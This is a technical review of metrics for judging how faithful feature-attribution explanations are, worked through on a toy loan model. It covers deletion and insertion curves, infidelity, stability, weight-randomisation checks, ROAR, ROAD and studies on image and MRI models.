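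The review sorts the groups into five levels according to how much a metric depends on the model and the data.

| Level | What the program needs | Groups | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Explanation only | The explanation and the input | 13 | Size |
| II. Observing the model | The model's outputs or internal activations | 13 | Running time, validity of counterfactuals |
| III. Changing the input | New runs of the model on altered inputs | 7 | Deletion, comprehensiveness, infidelity, stability |
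| IV. Changing the model | A copy of the model with altered or retrained weights | 6 | Weight randomisation |
| V. Special set-up | Data or a model with a known explanation | 2 | Synthetic data |

Metrics at the first three levels can score a particular explanation in the system where people will use it. Metrics from level IV onwards assess the explanation method under altered conditions. A level IV test could show a lender that a method generally responds to what a model has learned, but not whether it correctly explained a particular loan rejection.

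### Size

The simplest metric counts the features that an explanation mentions:

size = number of features i with |φᵢ| > τ

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and τ is a threshold. A lower score is better, on the assumption that people understand short explanations more easily. The metric can be computed from the attributions alone, without access to the model.

With a threshold of 0, occlusion and Shapley values both have size 3 for the applicant who scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.28 leaves one feature in the Shapley explanation (history, at 0.3) and all three in the occlusion explanation. A threshold of 0.4 leaves no features in the Shapley explanation and two in the occlusion explanation, so the empty explanation gets the best score. Because the occlusion values are larger overall, a fixed threshold treats the two methods unequally. Researchers can rescale all attributions to a common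 range first or, as Warnecke and colleagues did, compute the size at many thresholds and combine the results.

Entropy avoids the threshold. It measures how evenly an explanation spreads importance over the features:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

Lower values are better. The value is 0 when one feature has all the importance and 1.585 when three features share it equally. The Shapley values score 1.579 and the occlusion values 1.549, so both explanations are nearly as spread out as they could be. The Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, can serve the same purpose, but it is higher for more concentrated explanations.

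Other forms of explanation have their own measures of size. Dembinsky and colleagues list a decision tree's depth or number of leaves, the number of rules and of conditions in each rule, and the number of words in a text. Samek and colleagues measured heatmaps by file size in bytes, since a sparse image compresses to a smaller file.

### Running time and other observations

Running time is usually the number of seconds a method takes to produce one explanation for a fixed model, dataset and computer. Lower is better. Because the result depends on the hardware, some researchers count steps instead. For n features, occlusion needs n + 1 runs of the model and exact Shapley values need 2ⁿ. The loan model has three features, so occlusion needs 4 runs and exact Shapley values need 8.

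A method that involves chance, such as LIME with randomly sampled copies, may also give different explanations for the same case. A program can run the method several times and report either the share of identical results or the average similarity between results. Higher scores are better. Occlusion and exact Shapley values always get the highest score because they involve no chance. A related metric changes the method's settings between runs. The linear surrogate of the loan model would score badly on this metric, because its ranking reversed when close copies received more weight.

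For counterfactuals, the usual check is validity, the share of proposed changes that really alter the decision:

validity = (number of counterfactuals z with decision(z) ≠ decision(x)) / (number of counterfactuals)

A higher score is better. At the lender's approval threshold of 0.5, "the applicant loses the job" is valid and "the applicant loses the repayment record" is not, so a method that proposed both would score 0.5.

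Messalas and colleagues looked for a stricter test of surrogate models than agreement with the original model's outputs, which was the measure of fidelity for Trepan Reloaded. They explained the surrogate and the original model with SHAP and measured how many of the most important features the two explanations share. Higher overlap is better, but the test relies on SHAP explaining both models faithfully.

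### Deletion and insertion curves

To test an attribution against the model more directly, a program has to change the input. The largest group of such metrics, with 75 source papers, removes features in the order that the explanation gives. The deletion curve works as follows:

1. The program ranks the features by their attributions.
2. It removes the most important feature and runs the model on what remains.
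3. It removes the next feature, runs the model again, and continues until no features are left.
4. It plots the score against the share of features removed and computes the area under the curve.

Let x₀ be the original input and xₖ the input without its k most important features. By the trapezoid rule, which joins the measured points with straight lines, the area is

deletion area = (1/n) × Σ [ s(xₖ₋₁) + s(xₖ) ] / 2, for k from 1 to n

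A lower value is better, because the model's score should drop sharply early on if the explanation has found the features that support that score. The model has to accept altered inputs and return a score for each one.

Few models can take an input with a missing feature, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematical assumptions behind attribution methods, lists common replacements that include zeros, the population average, values sampled from the training data and blurred images. The choice of replacement can change the results. The loan scores here all use 0.

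| Features removed | Shapley order (history, income, employment) | Occlusion order (income, employment, history) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Two | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Three | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Deletion area | 0.40 | 0.433 |

Income and employment tie under both methods, but swapping them leaves the areas unchanged because the model treats them alike.

The Shapley order scores better, although its first removal does less damage. Once income has been removed, removing employment has no effect, so the occlusion order gains nothing from its second step. The best possible order is income, history, employment, with an area of 0.333. Neither method produces it, and it would be an odd ranking of importance, since it puts income first and employment last when the formula treats them identically. Researchers often include random rankings as a baseline. The average area over all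 six orders is 0.389, so a random ranking would on average beat both methods, even though each computes exactly what it is meant to compute.

The insertion curve starts with every feature removed and restores the most important ones first. The area is computed the same way, but higher is better, because restoring the features that a good explanation ranks highest should recover the score quickly. The Shapley order gives scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, for an area of 0.433. The occlusion order gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, for an area of 0.40. The order that was best for deletion is the worst for insertion, at 0.333, because it restores income and then history, which do not interact.

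Dembinsky and colleagues treat deletion as a test of correctness (whether the highlighted features are necessary) and insertion as a test of completeness (whether they are enough). They point out that restoring the most important features first is equivalent to deleting the least important first, since the model sees the same inputs in reverse order.

Another summary of these curves, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the fall in the score. Higher is better, and the Shapley order again scores higher. A further summary takes the area from deleting the least important features first and subtracts the ordinary deletion area. The difference should be positive. For the loan model it is 0.033 with Shapley values but −0.033 with occlusion, so the score falls faster when the features occlusion ranks as least important are deleted first.

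A third variant, from Nguyen, counts how many features the program must remove before the decision changes. A lower count is better, and this time occlusion scores better than Shapley. Occlusion needs one removal, because removing income lowers the score to 0.4 and the lender rejects the applicant. The Shapley order needs two, because removing the repayment record first leaves the score at 0.6.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

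DeYoung and colleagues designed comprehensiveness and sufficiency for language models, where an explanation is often a rationale, a selection of words from the text. For an attribution, the rationale R is usually the k features with the highest values. The formulas are

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the program deletes the rationale, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the program deletes everything except the rationale, and lower is better. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, since a high value means the rationale is insufficient. Each metric requires one extra run of the model per rationale.

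If the explanation may name only one feature, Shapley values select history. Deleting history lowers the loan score from 0.9 to 0.6, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. Keeping only history gives a score of 0.4, so sufficiency is 0.5. Occlusion selects income. Deleting income lowers the score to 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.5. Keeping only income gives the base score of 0.1, so sufficiency is 0.8. Occlusion therefore does better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better, and Shapley values do better on sufficiency, where lower is better.

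Both results reverse if the explanation may name two features. The Shapley pair is history and income. Deleting it leaves a score of only 0.1, because employment adds nothing without income, so its comprehensiveness is 0.8. The occlusion pair is income and employment. Deleting it leaves history's contribution intact, so its comprehensiveness is 0.5. But the model scores 0.6 with only the occlusion pair and 0.4 with only the Shapley pair, so sufficiency is 0.3 for occlusion and 0.5 for Shapley.

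Papers that introduce an explanation method often use this pair of metrics to support it. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, generated some changes to an input that reversed a model's decision and others that did not. Their method ranks features by how differently they are distributed in the two sets. They tested it on numerical features from a diabetes dataset and a heart disease dataset, with a different type of classifier for each, and report that it was more faithful than the established methods by both metrics. Doing well on both is better evidence than doing well on one, because the two can easily disagree. However, two metrics and two datasets are not enough to support their conclusion that the explanations are therefore more reliable.

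### Infidelity

A deletion curve uses the order of the features and ignores the numbers. If the Shapley value of history were 30 instead of 0.3, the area would stay at 0.40. Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed, tests the numbers themselves:

infidelity = E[ ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )² ]

I is a randomly chosen perturbation, a list of the amounts to subtract from each feature. φ·I multiplies each amount by that feature's attribution and adds the results, which gives the fall in the model's score that the explanation predicts. The bracket contains the actual fall. E is the average over many perturbations, and a lower result is better. The model must return a score for every perturbed input.

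Suppose each perturbation removes one of the three loan features, chosen at random. Occlusion has an infidelity of 0 by definition, because an occlusion value is the fall in the model's output after a single removal. The Shapley values for income and employment are both 0.25, but removing either feature lowers the output by 0.5, so the infidelity of the Shapley values is (0.0625 + 0.0625 + 0) / 3, or 0.042.

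If the perturbation instead removes any of the seven possible sets of features with equal probability, occlusion's infidelity rises to 0.071. Occlusion predicts a fall of 1.0 when income and employment are removed together, twice the real fall of 0.5, and it overestimates by the same amount when all the features are removed. Shapley values are right in both of those cases and wrong only when just one of the two is removed, which gives an infidelity of 0.036. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores better.

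Faithfulness correlation, from Bhatt and colleagues, is less sensitive to scale. The program removes random sets of features of a fixed size and correlates the actual falls in the model's output with the sums of the removed features' attributions. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1. With sets of one feature, occlusion scores 1 and Shapley values score −1. With sets of two, the scores are reversed. Three features yield only three sets of either size, and two of those sets always give the same values, so the correlation has to be 1 or −1. It would be less extreme in a larger model.

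A simpler check compares the sum of all the attributions with the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline. The two should be equal. They are equal for Shapley values, which add up to 0.8, but differ by 0.5 for occlusion. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness, in a different sense from the Co-12, and stress that for methods such as integrated gradients it is a mathematical theorem, not an empirical finding. For those methods, passing the check shows only that the program computed the values accurately.

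### Why the metrics choose different winners

| Metric | Better | Shapley values | Occlusion | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | Lower | 0.40 | 0.433 | Shapley |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0.433 | 0.40 | Shapley |
| Removals before the decision changes | Lower | 2 | 1 | Occlusion |
| Comprehensiveness, one feature | Higher | 0.3 | 0.5 | Occlusion |
| Comprehensiveness, two features | Higher | 0.8 | 0.5 | Shapley |
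| Sufficiency, one feature | Lower | 0.5 | 0.8 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, two features | Lower | 0.5 | 0.3 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, single removals | Lower | 0.042 | 0 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, all sets | Lower | 0.036 | 0.071 | Shapley |

The methods disagree because of the 0.5 that income and employment contribute jointly. If the model only added up separate contributions, occlusion and Shapley values would be identical and the methods would tie in every row. Because the two features interact, one number per feature cannot show both that removing either feature lowers the output by 0.5 and that removing both lowers it by no more than that. Occlusion captures the first fact and Shapley values the second, and each metric checks only one of them.

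Scores can also disagree about which explanation is best in a model where adding a feature never lowers the output, so the problem doesn't depend on erratic behaviour by the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct such a model with four binary features and compare three attributions for the same prediction. The model's output is 20 when all features are present. The first attribution matches the effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is 0. The second has the best sufficiency (13, against 14 and 19, where lower is better), and the third has the best comprehensiveness (19, against 15 and 14, where higher is better).

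Shanklin and colleagues argue that such metrics test different claims. Infidelity and faithfulness correlation test whether an attribution predicts how the score will change. Comprehensiveness and deletion test whether the score depends on certain features. Sufficiency and insertion test whether those features can support the score on their own. The attribution alone doesn't show which claim is meant. Shanklin and colleagues think the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle this either, so it has to depend on what the explanation is used for.

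Their example is close to the loan model. A US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting the reasons by their Shapley values, measured from the profile of an approved applicant. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons will list the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting either omitted factor would have lowered the risk score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the lender's record of credit use was wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

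That seems to favour occlusion, but Shanklin and colleagues also give a counterexample. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so occlusion gives both a value of 0 and misses the penalty entirely. They conclude that the purpose of the notice can count against a ranking without supplying a rule to replace it.

Given this argument, researchers shouldn't expect the metrics to converge, but a developer can also abuse it by computing all nine rows of the table and then finding a purpose to suit whichever row looks best. The justification is more convincing if the developer gives it before computing the scores.

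### Stability

Stability metrics, which Dembinsky and colleagues place under continuity, test whether similar inputs receive similar explanations. For most of these metrics, the program makes small changes to the input and explains the model's prediction again each time. This can take a lot of computation if a single explanation already needs thousands of model runs.

The local Lipschitz estimate, from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, is the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

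L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over inputs x′ near x

The double bars denote the length of a list of numbers, usually the square root of the sum of their squares. Maximum sensitivity, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division and fixes a radius r instead:

maximum sensitivity = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over inputs x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

Relative stability, from Agarwal and colleagues, uses proportional changes:

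relative stability = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max( ‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε )

The division inside the bars is done feature by feature, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Two other versions replace the change in the input with the change in the model's internal activations or in its output. Lower scores are better for all of these metrics.

The loan model's inputs cannot change by small amounts, so an applicant's nearest neighbours are those who differ in one feature. If the applicant who scores 0.9 loses their job, the Shapley values for income, employment and repayment record go from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.3 to 0, 0 and 0.3, a change of length 0.354. The occlusion values for income and employment each fall from 0.5 to 0, a change of length 0.707. Losing the income instead has the same effect, and losing the repayment record changes both explanations by 0.3. Since each neighbour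 is at distance 1, the local Lipschitz estimate and the maximum sensitivity are both 0.354 for Shapley values and 0.707 for occlusion.

Much of the gap comes from scale. A method could halve its maximum sensitivity by dividing all its attributions by two, which would tell the user nothing new. Relative stability removes this advantage, and the two methods tie on it because the attributions for income and employment fall by 100% in both.

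Some metrics count only neighbours with the same prediction as the original. At the approval threshold of 0.5, that leaves only the applicant without a repayment record, and the methods tie at 0.3 even without the proportional scaling. The restriction is sensible. Losing the job lowers the model's score by 0.5, so a faithful explanation ought to change too, and without the restriction a stability metric can penalise a method for reflecting that change. An explanation that never changed would get a perfect score of 0 on every version of the metric.

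The maximum is also hard to find when the inputs are continuous. A program tries a limited number of neighbours and reports the largest value it finds, so the true maximum may be higher. Adversarial tests search more deliberately. Some look for a slight change to an image that transforms the heatmap but not the prediction. Others look for a change that alters the prediction but leaves the heatmap almost identical, which may be the more dangerous failure for someone who relies on the heatmap to notice that something is wrong.

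### Randomising the model's weights

A level IV test changes the model but not the input. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and explaining the same image again. If the saliency map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network had learned. In the same study, they compared saliency maps with an edge detector's output.

Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, describe two versions of the test. The cascading version randomises layers one after another and leaves each one random, so the changes accumulate. The independent version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others unchanged, which shows which layers a method responds to. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with three similarity measures. One was the structural similarity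 index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. In this test, lower similarity is better.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps looked the same after some layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation suppresses negative signals as it traces a prediction back to the pixels, and guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. The result for integrated gradients was unclear. Its maps still showed the outline of the object, although their numerical values had changed, and according to Sriram and Conati, the 2018 paper did not state whether the method had passed.

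That unclear case illustrates their main criticism. The original test had no threshold for when two maps are similar, so the verdict depended on the viewer. It also used a handful of images, and nobody could tell whether the results held for the rest of the dataset. Sriram and Conati revised the independent version to address both points. They define a method's sensitivity for an image as

S = (1/|L|) × Σ [ 1 − SSIM(original map, map after randomising layer l) ]

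where the sum runs over the layers and |L| is their number. They then average S over all the images. A method counts as sensitive if the average is at least 0.01, which corresponds to an SSIM of 0.99. They took this limit from earlier research in which people rated the similarity of low- and high-resolution images and found pairs above 0.99 practically indistinguishable.

The revision makes results comparable, but the test is very easy to pass. In the ratings it relies on, an SSIM between 0.95 and 0.99 still meant "good" similarity, so a heatmap that most viewers would take for the original can count as changed. Averaging makes the test even easier to pass. If a method is completely insensitive to nine of a network's ten layers, an SSIM of 0.8 for the tenth gives S = 0.02, and the method passes. For a single image, Sriram and Conati also require sensitivity to every layer, which would catch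 this case, but their criterion for a dataset uses only the average. They do allow stricter thresholds and the exclusion of layers found not to matter to the predictions.

The measure of similarity can also decide the outcome. If the weight of 0.5 in the loan model is replaced with a random number, and that number is 0.2, the Shapley values become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and the occlusion values become 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Both explanations have changed, but a comparison of rankings would show no reaction from Shapley values, because history ranks first before and after. If the random number is 0.7, the occlusion ranking stays the same instead. The test therefore needs more than one random draw and more than one measure of similarity.

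Dembinsky and colleagues describe several other revisions. Hedström and colleagues average the results over noisy copies of each input, which makes them less dependent on chance. Sixt and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and insert random activations at one layer. Kindermans and colleagues shift all the inputs by a constant and adjust the network's first layer to cancel the shift, so that its computations stay the same. A sound explanation should then stay the same too, and any change counts against the method. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues train a network on randomly shuffled labels and check whether its explanations differ from those of a properly trained one. Other level IV metrics involve retraining the model after removing the features that an explanation ranks highest.

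Passing a randomisation test is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that returned new random dots for every request would always pass, because its maps would never resemble each other. Adebayo and colleagues presented the test as a sanity check, and Sriram and Conati likewise regard sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. Failing the test is more informative, provided that the randomised layers mattered to the prediction.

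Sensitivity to the weights also leaves explanations open to manipulation. Researchers including Heo and Dimanov have shown that small, carefully chosen changes to a model's weights can alter its explanations while its predictions stay almost the same. A lender could use such changes to hide a model's reliance on a feature that the law forbids it to consider. Metrics of resistance to this manipulation penalise large changes in the explanation, whereas randomisation tests penalise small ones. The two are compatible only because randomisation destroys the model's predictions and the manipulation largely preserves them, so anyone who reports either score also needs to report how the predictions changed.

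## Tests of whether the scores measure faithfulness

The deletion areas for the loan model rest on an arbitrary choice, since the program set every removed feature to 0. It could have used 0.5 instead, which is the population average if half of all applicants have each feature. Keeping both explanations and changing only the replacement value gives these scores:

| Features removed | Shapley order (history, income, employment) | Occlusion order (income, employment, history) |
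|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.525 |
| Three | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Deletion area | 0.629 | 0.604 |

With a replacement value of 0, the Shapley order has the better (lower) area, 0.40 against 0.433 for the occlusion order. The ranking reverses once the replacement value exceeds 0.2, so the occlusion order is better at 0.5, even though the model and the explanations are unchanged.

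Explanation methods also need a replacement value, and both explanations here were calculated with 0. With 0.5, the Shapley values would be 0.1875 for income, 0.1875 for employment and 0.15 for history. That is the same order as occlusion, so the two methods would tie. A benchmark that fixes one replacement value for the metric but lets each method keep its own default can favour a method just because its default matches the metric's value.

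### Eleven ways to remove a pixel

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of replacement for removed pixels matters for image models. The researchers explained the predictions of ResNet50, a widely used image network, with more than 15 attribution methods and computed deletion scores on over 2,000 photographs. They used eleven kinds of replacement across the experiments. Some filled the removed pixels with noise or a single colour, some shuffled pixels, and two scrambled the image's frequency components.

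The deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement values. The insertion ranking was much steadier, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a sign of quality. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80% of the insertion score came from steps where the image was still unlike the training data. They judged likeness by the distance between the network's internal activations for the image and those for the nearest training image. In their view, methods score well on insertion mostly by quickly making the image resemble the training data. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. When they repeated the test on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, the deletion ranking was as unstable as before and the insertion ranking became less steady.

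Blücher and colleagues had hoped that subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score would stop the ranking from depending on the replacement. Picard and colleagues tried this with 10 replacements and 12 methods, but it still did. In the loan model, changing the replacement from 0 to 0.5 also changes the ranking. The difference goes from 0.033 to −0.025 for the Shapley order and from −0.033 to 0.025 for the occlusion order.

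Picard and colleagues also find the problem in linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add the results. If removal sets a feature to 0, the best deletion order ranks the features by weight times value, and occlusion and integrated gradients both produce that order. If removal adds random noise to a feature instead, the best order depends only on the weights.

The score 2a + b is 10 when a = 3 and b = 4. Setting a to 0 lowers the score to 4, while setting b to 0 lowers it only to 6. Deletion favours low scores, so a should be removed first. If removal instead adds noise between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, then removing a raises the expected score to 11 and removing b raises it to 10.5, so b should be removed first.

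Picard and colleagues' proposition puts the largest weight first in the noise case, which would favour plain gradients. This seems to be a mistake, because the noise they define is never negative. It therefore raises the score through every positive weight, so the smallest weight should go first. The mistake changes which methods benefit, but their conclusion that the replacement determines the best order still holds.

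Picard and colleagues argue that the replacement for a deleted part of an image should remove information and also keep the image similar to the training data. None of the existing replacements did both well. Even a generative model that paints in a realistic background can leave the information in place. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, the model may replace the deleted snow with more snow. For each network, Picard and colleagues instead generated a picture that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer close to zero. This improved the trade-off, but they had no correct explanations against which to check whether the ranking was also more accurate.

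### Inputs unlike the training data

Realistic replacements matter because a model's behaviour on strange inputs may reveal little about its behaviour on ordinary ones. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) made this objection to deletion tests in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. If a network's accuracy falls after a program greys out part of each image, the cause may be the loss of important pixels or the unfamiliar grey areas.

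The loan model has the same weakness. Its formula multiplies income by employment, but a formula that takes the smaller of the two would give each real applicant the same score as the original, because each feature is 0 or 1. The formulas differ only for impossible applicants, such as one with an employment value of 0.5. With a replacement value of 0.5, the second formula gives a deletion area of 0.65 for the Shapley order and 0.667 for the occlusion order, so the Shapley order wins again. The training data can't determine which formula a learning algorithm will find, so the winner depends on how the model happens to score impossible applicants.

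Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of the test images correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network had failed largely because it had never seen such images.

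### Retraining after removal

Their solution is called ROAR, for RemOve And Retrain:

1. The program explains the network's prediction for every training and test image.
2. In each image, it replaces a fixed share of the most important pixels with the average colour.
3. It trains a new network of the same design, from scratch, on the altered training images.
4. It measures the new network's accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy counts as evidence of a better explanation method.

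Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, so the ranking looked good. When the model was retrained, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

They then applied ROAR to three image datasets, training five networks for each altered version of the data. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and often did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image, didn't help either. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance.

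A poor ROAR score doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, however, because ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one being explained. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on counterfactual baselines for image explanations, points out that ROAR is better at showing whether a method finds the key features of the dataset than whether it explains a particular model. Suppose a lender's data contain two identical columns for employment and the model uses only the first. A faithful explanation names the first column. If ROAR removes that column and retrains the model, the new model can use the second column without losing accuracy, so the faithful explanation gets a poor score.

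Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the problem of redundant features. They recommend removing features in several stages and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all the copies are gone. They also argue that if accuracy falls, the removed features were very likely informative to the original model. This is plausible, but the new model could also have depended on a feature that the original model ignored. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and it produces a score for a method as a whole, so it can't show whether a single saliency map is faithful.

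Blurring exposes a different fault. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps before applying ROAR. A blur has access only to the finished map, so it can't add information about the network. They state this formally with the data processing inequality:

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

Here A is the original map, Ã is the blurred map, X is the image, and Z stands for the network and the explanation method. The function I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, here with the image held fixed.

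Blurring still tended to improve the ROAR score. Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons, covering three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. A Gaussian blur lowered the retrained network's accuracy in 76 of them, and max-pooling, which replaces each value in the map with the largest value nearby, lowered it in 74. Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse, showed no clear pattern. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had earlier reported a similar effect. Its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM until the researchers smoothed the maps, and about the same afterward.

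Song and colleagues also construct a case in which ROAR gives a correct explanation a worse score than one that contains no information about the model. Suppose that a label always equals the first of two independent binary features, and that a model may use either feature. One explanation correctly reports which feature the model uses. Another always names the first feature, whatever the model does. Removing the first feature destroys all the information about the label, so the second explanation scores better on average.

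The inequality alone doesn't prove that blurring makes explanations worse in practice. It applies to the complete map, whereas ROAR uses only the pixels above a threshold, and blurring could sometimes make that selection reflect the network better. A comparison of random removals is more convincing. On photographs of birds, the retrained network was 71.0% accurate after half the pixels were removed at random, but only 28.2% accurate after a random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither removal used information about the network, so the difference comes from the shape of the removed area. Across the methods Song and colleagues tested, the smoothness of the maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

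### Replacements that are harder to detect

The shape of the removed area can also leak information. If a saliency map highlights a bird precisely, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Accuracy then stays high, and the explanation looks worse than it is. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD (Remove and Debias) to reduce this leak by filling each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the edges of the hole harder to detect.

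ROAD doesn't remove the bias towards blurred maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their 81 comparisons with ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 and max-pooling in 76. They still consider both tests useful, but recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores. Their evidence comes from images, where neighbouring pixels contain similar information. The bias may take another form in text or tables.

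F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces full retraining with a single round of fine-tuning, which trains the network a little further on inputs with random parts removed so that gaps become familiar. The explanations play no role in this step, so the network can't learn to make predictions from the shape of their masks. The test then removes only a random portion of the features that the explanation selected, which keeps the gaps similar to those from fine-tuning. This addresses the objections about unfamiliar inputs and leaks more directly than ROAR does. But fine-tuning still changes the network, so a lender who wants to explain a decision by the original model would have to show that the two models behave alike.

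### A breast MRI study

Transformers allow another solution, attention masking, which stops the network from attending to the removed patches and so needs no replacement value. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared masking with three replacement values, using 116 test scans and a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The replacement values were a black value and a white value, both outside the range found in the test scans, and the lowest intensity in the scan itself.

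The table shows deletion scores, where lower is better, for a random ranking and four of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients.

| Method | Black | Lowest intensity | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
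| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method did much better than a random ranking, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With attention masking, HiResCAM did much better than random. Poolpol and colleagues write that the methods resemble random rankings under fixed-intensity replacement in general, but their figures support this only for black patches. With white patches, Grad-CAM scored 0.332, against 0.409 for a random ranking.

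They also emphasise that the best method depends on the replacement. Gradient Attention Rollout leads with black, Grad-CAM leads with white and lowest intensity, and the two tie under attention masking. But their 95% confidence intervals overlap in every column, so the study gives stronger evidence that the replacement can determine whether a method beats chance than that it determines which of these two methods is better.

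Grad-CAM explains one class, such as "malignant", while attention rollout produces the same map for every class. Deletion measures the network's confidence in one class, which gives class-specific maps an advantage. To make a second, fairer comparison, Poolpol and colleagues averaged the class-specific maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, behind the 0.407 of the last layer's raw attention weights. Grad-CAM's original lead therefore came at least partly from its maps being class-specific.

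The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. An explanation can be faithful to a poor model, so this doesn't invalidate the comparison, but the ranking may differ for a more accurate network. Attention masking also has no direct equivalent in networks without attention.

### Reliability measures from psychological testing

Another approach is to test whether a metric gives consistent results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), before most of this work on replacement values, with reliability measures that psychologists use for their tests. A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, but they argue that an unreliable one can't be valid. They compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on one small network and 10,000 images.

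In their analogy, each image is a judge that ranks the saliency methods. If a metric is reliable, the judges should agree. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance would produce. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for the AOPC after replacing the 100 most important pixels with the average colour. With random colours, it fell to 0.22. For a metric that correlates each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel, alpha never exceeded 0.18.

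Low agreement between images can occur even when the metric is right, though, because one method may be more faithful for some images and another for others. In the loan model, occlusion and Shapley values disagree about the applicant who scores 0.9 but give identical explanations for an applicant with no job, so even a perfect metric couldn't rank the two methods the same way for every applicant. A low alpha is still a good reason not to apply an average ranking to a single image.

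Tomsett and colleagues also compared the metrics with one another. One metric measures how far the network's score falls when the most important pixels are removed first, and another measures how far it falls when the least important are removed first. For SHAP, the two falls had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A large fall is good in the first test and bad in the second, so SHAP tended to do badly in one test on the images where it did well in the other.

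The edge detector was among the best performers when the test replaced the least important pixels first. It assigns low importance to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little that helps the network. A method can therefore score well here without any knowledge of the model, which is a clearer fault than the low alphas. Tomsett and colleagues warn that their results, from one network and one dataset, show only that metrics can be unreliable. They advise researchers to repeat the checks on their own models.

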